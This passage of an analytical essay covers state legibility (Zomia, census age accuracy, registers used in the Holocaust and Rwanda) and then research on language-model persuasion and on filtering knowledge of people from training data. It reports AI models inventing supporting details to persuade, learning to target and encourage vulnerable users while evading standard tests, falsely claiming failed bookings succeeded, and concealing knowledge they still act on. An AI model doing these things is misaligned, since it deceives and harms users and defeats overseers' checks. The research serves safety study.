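Scott's later book, *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), is about people who avoided governments in a highland region he calls Zomia, which stretches from Vietnam to northeastern India. He estimates that the region covers 2.5 million square kilometres and has about 100 million inhabitants, according to a review in *Connections*. Delalande's *Zomia, Land Without State* (2013) summarises Scott's account of these mountains as a refuge from lowland states for two thousand years.

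Land Portal's *The art of not being governed* lists some of the ways the hill peoples stayed free. They lived scattered across rough country and grew crops that let them move. They changed their ethnic identity when it suited them, and they kept their history in spoken form so they could revise their family trees. The last two practices would make it hard to compile a register of them. But steep hills keep out soldiers as well as surveyors, so we can't tell from this case how much of their freedom came from being unknown and how much from being hard to reach.

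Historians and anthropologists have also questioned whether people lived this way to avoid the state. Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010) reports that the historian Victor Lieberman tested Scott's theory on highland Burma and found problems with several parts of it. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth, quoted in a comment there, thought Scott's conclusions suffered from "a failure of comparative method". Answering him would involve checking whether people in similar hills with no powerful state nearby lived in much the same way. A reviewer in Reviews in History is uneasy about the influence on Scott of Edmund Leach, an anthropologist who said that facts often bored him.

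The economic historian Brad DeLong makes a different objection in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010). The sixth-century emperor Justinian knew little about what went on in the Roman countryside, but this didn't free the people who lived there, because landlords ruled them instead. Justinian's ignorance limited his own power and increased that of one landlord, Flavius Apion, who headed Justinian's bureaucracy and had armed men who beat tenants who displeased him.

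Soviet Central Asia in the 1920s is a better test of the effect of missing records, because Russian forces had conquered the region decades earlier. *The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang, 2013) describes how the new government banned child marriage and required couples to register their marriages with proof of age. Many Muslim men went to a mullah instead and didn't report the births of their children. An official can't easily prove that a bride is too young if nobody has recorded her birth, and the new family laws had little effect outside the main cities. The region's size and nomadic population also made the laws hard to enforce, but people did keep part of their lives out of the government's control by withholding quite simple facts.

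### What errors in census ages measure

Lee and Zhang used this connection between governments and birthdays to measure legibility. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so a census of them records too many people as 30 or 40 and too few as 31 or 39. Governments reduce this error by giving people reasons to know their age, such as voting and conscription, by issuing documents with birth dates, and by teaching arithmetic in schools.

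The *Myers index* measures the error on a scale from 0 to 90. It is roughly the percentage of people who would have to change the last digit of their age to make all ten digits equally common. Knowt reports an average of 8.2 across 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012. The index was 0.18 for Canada's 1991 census and 45.67 for Pakistan's 1973 census.

The 2017 paper compared these scores with income tax collected in the provinces of 12 countries, and provinces with more accurate ages collected more. A rise of one standard deviation in accuracy (a typical difference between provinces) went with a rise in revenue of about 0.3 standard deviations in one model and 0.1 in another. Tax as a share of the province's economy rose by about 0.06. In a separate comparison of up to 111 countries, those with more accurate ages also had fewer infant deaths and more literate adults.

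Lee and Zhang call these results suggestive and don't claim that better information caused the higher revenue. The direction of cause is especially unclear with this measure. If schools and conscription teach people their ages, accurate ages are partly a result of a government's power, and they would accompany high taxes even if tax officials never used the census. The errors may also reflect something else. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, in *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, re-examine their causes in nineteenth-century Italy, using differences by province, education, sex and marital status.

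*Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, a study of colonial Mexico, has a better way to separate cause from effect. A new method of refining silver made it much easier for the Spanish Crown to observe how much each district produced. Direct royal rule then grew more in mining districts than elsewhere. Since the change began with a technology and not with a stronger government, it is fairly good evidence that information increased the Crown's power. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), in *No taxation without informational foundation*, reach a similar conclusion from statistics on many countries and the histories of Argentina and Chile. But *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of Napoleon's land register in France, argues that the benefits of good records may be only local when political conditions are unstable.

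### Registers used for persecution

The strongest evidence that missing information protected people comes from cases where governments set out to find and kill them. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reviews ten cases in which officials used population data for serious abuses or tried to collect data that would probably have aided such abuses. Six of these cases were part of the Holocaust.

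Before the Second World War, the Netherlands built a register for ordinary administration and social research that was meant to follow every resident "from cradle to grave". After the German invasion, the head of the registration office, J. L. Lentz, quickly adapted it to produce special registers of Jews and Roma. In May 1941 Amsterdam's statistical office drew a map, which Scott reproduces, with one dot for every ten Jews. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France.

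These countries differed in many other ways, so the figures alone don't show the register's effect. A comparison within the Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, even though they had fewer local connections, which might have made them easier to catch. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many of the refugees had avoided registration. Having already fled the Nazis once, they may also have been quicker to hide.

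A state can sometimes persecute people without knowing their names. It can use what Seltzer and Anderson call *mesodata*, which are counts for very small areas rather than records of individuals. In early 1942, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, to help it remove them to internment camps. Soldiers could use these counts to find the right blocks, but a total for the whole of Los Angeles would have been little use to them.

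In the 1930s, Belgian administrators in Rwanda used a register to sort people into Hutu and Tutsi, fixing categories that had been much looser. Local offices were still sending monthly lists classified by these categories to the capital when the genocide began in April 1994. The organisers used the lists to plan the killing, though Seltzer and Anderson say historians had yet to establish the details.

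The surest protection, in their view, is never to record which group a person belongs to. The Dutch removed religion from their register soon after the war, and a French law of 1978 restricts storing data on race, religion and political opinion. But nobody can know in advance what a future persecutor will look for, and some regimes have targeted people for living in cities or being able to read. Some vulnerable groups also want governments to count them, so that they have evidence of discrimination. Legal promises of secrecy offer even weaker protection because governments can suspend them, as the United States did with census confidentiality in both world wars.

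Seltzer and Anderson expect that leaving out such data would make persecutors less efficient, so that fewer people die, though they don't claim it would prevent persecution. Theirs is only the weaker claim, that information helps a controller, but it matters a great deal in these cases.

### Finding people and understanding them

In 1884 officials on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona gave every Apache man a numbered brass tag, with a different shape for each tribe, and punished anyone who didn't wear it. An officer who served there later recalled that, in a deer poaching case, the investigating officer lined up the band, walked along it looking only at the tags, and picked out the men he wanted. He didn't have to know their names, much less what they thought. The tags didn't model the men who wore them, but they gave him close control over individuals.

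The historical cases can be sorted by what officials had to know:

| Use of power | What officials needed to know |
|---|---|
| Taxing a village as a whole | Where it was and roughly what it could pay |
| Taxing land | The boundaries, owner and likely yield of each plot |
| Conscripting soldiers | Names, ages and homes |
| Moving a population | Where people lived and where to send them |
| Arresting members of a group | Who belonged to it, and their addresses or a count for each block |
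| Changing how people farm or marry | Local conditions, what people did every day and how they would respond |

Only the last row requires much knowledge of how people think. In the other rows, officials used a simple population model, assuming that most people would rather pay or move than be punished, but they hardly needed records to know that. Being hard to find protected people from conscription or arrest, and a government that understood them badly could still conscript or arrest them if it had their addresses.

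Even when a government needed people to work carefully, it could sometimes manage without understanding them. Scott compares wheat, which survives rough treatment, with raspberries, which need pruning, quick picking and gentle handling. Soviet collective farms grew wheat under central orders but generally left fruit and vegetables to individual households, who looked after the plants because they had a personal interest in the crop.

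## Experiments on persuasion by language models

Of the four kinds of control, persuasion should depend most on knowledge of the person. With language models, researchers can measure how much that knowledge matters by giving a model facts about its listener or withholding them, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how many people change their minds.

### A game with three proposals

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests for *planning theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone believes and wants and then plan how to change it. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target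 starts out knowing only five.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes all three things. If every rise counts as one point and every fall as minus one, the target might score the proposals like this:

| | At the start | After two well-chosen facts | After all four missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposal B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Proposal C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

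The two well-chosen facts are that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. The other two missing facts favour B, so a persuader who tells the target everything loses. The right facts to choose depend on what the target wants and already knows. The persuader can see both in the REVEALED condition but has to ask or guess in the HIDDEN condition.

Guessing rarely works. If a persuader states $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

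$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

The first factor is the chance of mentioning neither of the two harmful facts. The second is the chance of mentioning both useful facts, given that no harmful one comes up. Their product peaks at 7.5%, at six facts.

In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that always picked the best proposal based on the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. In the second, people played the target, using values the experimenters assigned to them, and earned a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people used their own values, so a persuader could also try to change what they cared about. The persuaders were either people or o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

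| Target | Condition | Success of human persuaders | Success of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | HIDDEN | 29% | 6% |
| Program | REVEALED | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | HIDDEN | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | REVEALED | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | HIDDEN | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | REVEALED | 54% | 94% |

When the target was a program, o3 did no better than chance if it wasn't shown the target's mental states. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, had failed in the same way in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). The human results for the first experiment also come from that paper. When the target was a person, o3 always did better than human persuaders, but the difference was statistically significant only in the REVEALED conditions.

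The third experiment's results are the least certain. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values, which left only 41 games with o3. If the excluded games are included, o3's lead over people in the HIDDEN condition becomes significant, but the benefit o3 got from seeing the target's mind is not significant.

### Persuading people without asking what they think

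o3 made little effort to find out what its human targets thought. In the HIDDEN conditions, it asked about their knowledge or values roughly once every two games, but it stated four or five facts per game, about twice as many as the human persuaders did.

Moore and colleagues also worked out what the program from the first experiment would have chosen after the same conversations. In the HIDDEN games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but its messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Judged by their assigned values, the people never chose a worse proposal than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. When two proposals tied, the program kept its first choice, while a person could switch to the one the persuader wanted. Some of o3's success therefore came from people agreeing to proposals that left them no worse off, which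 is a weak form of control.

Other successes look more worrying. In one game about ocean energy, a target using her own values asked how proposal B would help marine life. The game specified only that B would help. o3 replied with made-up details about slow, shielded turbines and a fund for restoring kelp and coral, and the target chose B.

Moore and colleagues conclude that a language model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. This seems right for o3, which lacked the skill in the first experiment and persuaded people anyway. But that doesn't mean o3 had no model of people. It had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a lot of information about which arguments convince people. The associations that Moore and colleagues describe o3 as relying on, between what people say and what persuades them, are a population model.

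Information about the individual also helped o3. Being shown the target's mental state raised its success rate from 6% to 65% against the program and from 43% to 94% against people with their own values. The rise from 51% to 66% in the second experiment could be due to chance. o3 used facts about a target well but was bad at collecting them. Human targets partly made up for this by volunteering what they wanted, which the program never did.

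The failure against the program may also have causes other than a missing theory of mind. Moore and colleagues mention weak planning over several steps and a poor fit with such an unhelpful partner.

A developer who cited o3's 6% as evidence of safety, in the way the 2025 paper on manipulation attacks describes, would have been wrong about o3's effect on ordinary people in a short conversation. But an overseer who checks every claim and volunteers nothing is more like the program than those people are, and Moore and colleagues expect planning theory of mind to matter more with people who think carefully about what they hear.

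### Facts about the issue and facts about the listener

The largest study of what makes language models persuasive found that facts about the issue matter much more than facts about the listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings they gave after the conversation with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

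Personalisation added only 0.43 points to the effect. The researchers tried three methods, giving the models information such as the participant's starting opinion, reasons for it, age and political party. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that depend heavily on the listener did worse than the basic instruction: recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's own experiences. Across the different instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be accurate, and the instruction to supply facts lowered the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.

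The researchers also trained a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts how far a reply will move the listener's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least a dozen possible replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points for open models, which anyone can download, and about 0.6 for commercial ones. It made a small open model roughly as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

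The reward model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tend to change minds. It is therefore almost purely a model of people in general, although its input also includes what the current listener has written so far. For open models, this general knowledge increased persuasion more than five times as much as personal details about the listener did.

Newer models have beaten expert human persuaders, apparently by supplying more information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against people. The models followed the same strategy of supplying facts. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

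The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The limit reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, about ten times what personalisation had added in 2025. That ratio is rough because the two figures come from different models and experiments. Still, a developer worried about persuasion might do better to limit how much an AI can say than to limit the information it has about its listener.

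### Evidence that knowing the individual helps

Personal information seems to matter more in other experiments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

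With these six facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of leaving the participant in greater agreement with it. This means that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts, its odds were 22% higher than a human opponent's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Having the facts did not measurably help human opponents.

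The result of directly comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts is less clear than it first seemed. The original paper reported a significant difference, with a 0.04 probability that a gap this large would arise by chance. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the probability at 0.07 after finding a calculation error. The best estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase, so the facts may have had no effect or a very large one.

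One possible reason for the difference from the 2025 study is that Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage. It couldn't present many facts, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that tailored messages can be more persuasive than generic ones, but that large studies find tailoring adds little to strong generic prompts.

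The kind of personal information may matter too. Matz, Teeny and colleagues matched ChatGPT's messages to readers' psychological profiles instead of basic facts such as age in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, the matched messages were more influential. But some of these studies measured how persuasive people found a message, and people can rate a message highly without acting on it.

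By contrast, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to a reader's personal attributes. It offers three possible explanations, including that the best argument on an issue is much the same for everyone and that GPT-4 was wrong about what particular groups believe. If GPT-4 was wrong, the result shows only that a bad model of people didn't help, and a more accurate one might help a great deal. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that the finding doesn't show that personalisation is ineffective.

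Personalisation can even make chatbots less persuasive. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used a survey the person had filled in, some used summaries of earlier conversations, and some used neither. After the first day, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take the advice than people with the other chatbots, though most of this gap closed by the end of the week. They became no closer to the chatbot than the others did, and accepted no more of its impossible suggestions in a test on the last day. The first day's result is hard to interpret, because the chatbots that used earlier conversations had none to use yet. The instruction to personalise alone may have made them less convincing.

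*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most of this research concerns public policy and studies people in Britain or the United States. Facts may be unusually effective on such topics. Getting a particular widow to transfer her savings may depend much more on knowing whom she trusts and what she fears, and no experiment of this kind could ethically test that.

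### Singling out the users who can be exploited

Averages can also hide the people for whom a model of the individual matters most. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users described a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of good advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

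Even when only 2% of users were exploitable in this way, the trained model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It identified them from cues in the text it had about them, even when that text didn't describe them as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original, because it misbehaved with so few users.

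The users weren't real, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not how often it does. It is still good evidence that an AI can learn to model individuals without anyone intending it to, simply because telling people apart earns a higher score.

In a different setting, the chatbot needed no such model. Users asked it to book a flight or something similar, and the booking system returned an error that the users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, a lie that works on nearly anyone until they discover they have no booking.

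### Changing beliefs by arranging what people see

An AI can also change someone's beliefs without arguing. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making one character believe that an object is in a room when it isn't. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but couldn't persuade them by talking. To make a character wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her away and then move it.

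GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people. Newer models did much better than older ones. On the 440 tasks that required a false belief, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded once, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 209 times and GPT-5 succeeded 350 times. Both people and models found false beliefs harder to create than true ones, which Slater and colleagues consider mildly encouraging for safety.

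This suggests that o3's failure in the HIDDEN game may not be a lasting feature of language models. But the two tests measure different things. Slater and colleagues' characters had no motives and went wherever the model sent them, so the model never had to find out what anyone wanted. It mainly had to track who had seen what and apply a rule about people in general, that they believe what they last saw. Slater and colleagues also caution that a model might succeed by a shortcut instead of reasoning as a person would.

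A real AI could seldom order people from room to room, but it might choose which messages someone receives or which search results come first. With that much power over what people see, it would have less need to persuade them.

### What a bar on individual models would have changed

If developers had given these systems no facts about the listener in advance, the AI's average effect of about 9 points in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues would have fallen by about 0.4 points. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 would have roughly matched its human opponents instead of beating them, if the estimates are right. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 would have failed against the program but still persuaded about half of the people. The 2026 contests against debaters would probably have ended the same way, because the AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Williams and colleagues'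 model would still have exploited vulnerable users, as long as it could detect the cues in what they wrote.

A stricter limit would also stop an AI from learning about its listener during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to this in 2025, when they gave some participants a fixed 200-word message, which can't respond to its reader, instead of a conversation. The message had an effect of about 7 points with both models tested, which was 71% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o and 66% with GPT-4.5. The conversations were also longer and had room for more facts, so learning about the listener can explain only part of the difference.

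The stricter bar would have made the most difference to the users whom Williams and colleagues' model singled out. Suppose the 2% of users who are exploitable score harmful encouragement at +1 and everyone else scores it at −1. A model that can tell users apart gains by encouraging only the exploitable ones, but a model that can't would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 by encouraging everyone, so training would teach it not to. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. The lie about the booking is one such trick, and the stricter bar wouldn't have prevented it.

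Banning personality profiles would have changed nothing in Slater and colleagues' tasks, because the characters had no personalities. A ban on tracking what each character had seen would have prevented most of the false beliefs, but it would also stop an assistant from remembering which of two colleagues had already read a report, so few developers would accept it.

Neither restriction would remove what these systems have learned about people in general. The reward model that added 2.32 points works without a profile of the listener, because it learned what persuades people from tens of thousands of others. To remove that knowledge too, a developer would have to keep it out of the training data.

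## Removing a subject from a model's training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in *pretraining*, when it practises predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn about a subject can remove text about it before pretraining. Researchers have done this with good results for medicine and dangerous biology, but people are quite a different subject.

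### Filtering by document and by token

The simplest method is to remove whole documents. A classifier, usually a much smaller model, scores every document, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold. If an article about a hydroponic farm mentions salmonella in one sentence, the developer must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article.

Token filtering removes only the sentence about the subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried two versions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In one, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never sees them. The second version is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the text.

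Both differ from *unlearning*, in which a developer trains a finished model further so that it stops producing what it has learned. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge without destroying it, so a little more training on the subject often brings it back. If a filter removed nearly everything about the subject from the training data, the model has no hidden knowledge to recover.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

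Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. They removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep biology. Medicine stood in for more dangerous subjects, which models this small can't learn well enough for a test.

They measured the effect as a *compute slowdown*. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the filter has slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 100. For their largest model, replacing medical tokens with blanks slowed learning by a factor of more than 7,000, while removing whole documents slowed it by a factor of about 30. The slowdown grew with the size of the model. The 7,000 figure seems to be partly extrapolated, because the computation used to train their models varied by only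 about a factor of 100, but the difference between the two methods is large at every size.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When answering health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced the models' ability in biology but did not measurably reduce their ability in other subjects.

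Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning. Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After the same training in refusing medical questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered other questions normally. Rathi and Radford think it only had to learn to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. But it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily have it discuss one and refuse the other.

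The method depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. The study's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and raising its error rate even slightly by adding random errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

### Dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training text of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They listed terms typical of research relevant to biological weapons and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, or 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of this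 knowledge, with little or no loss in other subjects.

The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers taught them some of what they had missed, but they still knew less than the unfiltered model. A model protected by *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, quickly lost that protection under further training, even on text unrelated to biology.

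O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't much, and that an attacker who can run 10,000 steps of training can easily run more. They expect attackers to be limited by the supply of good text, since the collection of papers and test questions the team used cost its makers over $200,000.

Filtering didn't stop models from using the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no defence withstood an attack that combined extra training with the abstracts.

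A separate experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Its other abilities didn't drop significantly.

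Chen and colleagues also found that, in trials, a large model following written instructions separated harmful from harmless documents better than their other classifiers. But adding it as a second check made the filter useless, and the trained model's score on weapons questions even rose slightly. They suspect that the trial documents, which an AI had written, didn't resemble real ones, and that harm is hard to define in a short set of instructions. "Text that teaches a model about people" would probably be even harder to define.

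### When the subject is people

Information about weapons comes from a small share of documents, most of which use distinctive words, whereas nearly all writing contains information about people. The sentence "The council closed the bridge because drivers kept ignoring the signs" is about a bridge, but it also teaches a reader that people disobey signs and that councils respond. A token filter could blank out everything after "bridge", but the model would then learn about the closure without learning its cause.

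Even a good filter would miss a lot of text about people. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a training set of 550 billion tokens (the amount O'Brien and colleagues used) is about people, and that the filter removes 90% of those tokens. The model would still train on 27.5 billion tokens about people, about 90 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach their filtered models biology. That text would already be in the training data, so nobody would have to spend $200,000 to collect it.

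Even small remnants of a removed subject can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from snippets in the English documents it was trained on. They also warn that very capable models might learn a removed subject from the few examples that slip through, in which case filtering would stop becoming more effective as models grow.

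When researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the text, such as a laboratory technique, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which take no special knowledge. Some knowledge of people is precise and some is general, so a filter could probably remove the findings of a particular experiment on obedience but would have much more trouble removing the fact that people like praise.

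Some social abilities may come from a narrower range of text. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) points out that much training text, such as news articles, probably doesn't require a reader to keep track of people's differing beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) shows that performance on false-belief tasks, in which a character hasn't seen that an object has moved, improves during pretraining and is best in large models trained on a lot of text. A developer might therefore weaken the ability to track beliefs by removing mainly fiction and conversation, but a model can learn that people like praise without that ability.

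### What a model can tell from ordinary writing

Filtering the training text also doesn't stop people from revealing things about themselves when they use the finished system. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) says that ordinary language carries information about its writer's identity, psychological state and social surroundings. It also reports that language models asked to polish texts keep the main content but make the writing styles more alike, reducing the variation in complexity by 21 to 50%. A developer could polish the training text this way to disguise its writers, but the rewritten text would still describe people.

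Models pick up information about people without being asked to. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examined the running summary that one kind of model keeps of what it has read. The researchers had the model read comments by 300 synthetic authors, then gave a separate program less than 0.2% of the numbers in the summary and none of the text. The program guessed the author's age to within five years 47.7% of the time. Always guessing the typical age would have succeeded 24.0% of the time. Real authors may be harder to place than synthetic ones.

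*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that models also estimate how expert the user is. The estimate changes with the user's education, which is reasonable, but also with income, race and gender. The effects of race and gender appeared in the models' internal activity but not in the reading level of their answers, so an overseer who checked only reading level would have missed them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how models infer a user's background from the wording of a prompt and adjust their answers, often without the user noticing.

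Their guesses about personality are much rougher. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated at about 0.3 with the people's own questionnaire answers, so they accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in those answers. A profile this rough would help a manipulator only a little.

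Identifying someone can be easier than finding out what they are like. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that identified users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles and posts. With internet access, it did work that would take a human investigator hours. An AI with no files on people could therefore assemble some if it could search the web.

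In the experiment with the abstracts, the filtered models lacked facts about biology but could use them when the prompt included them. Similarly, a user who asks for advice puts facts about himself in the prompt, and the developer can't remove them without removing the question. A filter might remove the general knowledge of how to use those facts, but a textbook on persuasion in the prompt could supply some of that knowledge.

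### Suppressing a behaviour and removing an ability

A cheaper approach is to train the finished model not to show what it has learned about people. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* illustrates how a model can still use knowledge it has been trained to hide. In this 2025 study, researchers trained models to fit their advice to the user's gender but never to state it. When asked about iron in the diet, a model might mention heavy periods to one user and intense workouts to another. When asked "What is my gender?", it replied that it couldn't determine such things.

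Ordinary safety training, which often teaches models not to claim that they are conscious, provides similar evidence. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, asked whether this training also weakens theory of mind. It might, since people seem to use related abilities to attribute thoughts to themselves, other people and things. They compared each of three small open models with a version in which they had reversed the effect of safety training.

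The altered versions rated chatbots about 2.3 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, for having a mind, and were more likely to describe themselves as conscious. They also rated animals higher and were more likely to express belief in God. But their scores on three theory-of-mind tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. Safety training had apparently suppressed talk of minds in machines and animals without weakening the models' ability to work out what people believe.

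This is good news for a developer who wants a helpful assistant that doesn't claim to be conscious. But it should worry a developer who wants an AI that can't model people, because a model may stop talking about minds and still be able to reason about them. The study doesn't show that theory of mind is impossible to remove, because the safety training wasn't aimed at it and Kim and colleagues didn't filter any training data.

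### The experiment nobody has published

No one appears to have published an experiment that removed psychology, persuasion or social reasoning from a model's training text and then measured the model's influence on people. Such an experiment would be the most important test of the second premise.

The closest proposal is in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Children who hear more words such as "know" and "believe" tend to develop theory of mind sooner, so the paper suggests training models on text with and without such words and comparing their theory of mind. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) makes a related case for small models trained on the kind of language young children hear, because researchers can control all of their training data.

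These experiments would measure how well a model reasons about beliefs, not how well it influences people, and a model can be good at one without being good at the other, as o3's success with human targets showed. Hu and colleagues also warn that a model can pass a theory-of-mind test for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to minds, such as not understanding that a transparent bag shows its contents.

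*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) addresses influence more directly, but it adds training material rather than removing it. It trains models further on persuasive arguments and on web pages about conspiracy theories to study how each stage affects persuasion. Even if the extra training makes a model more persuasive, the model could still be fairly persuasive without it.

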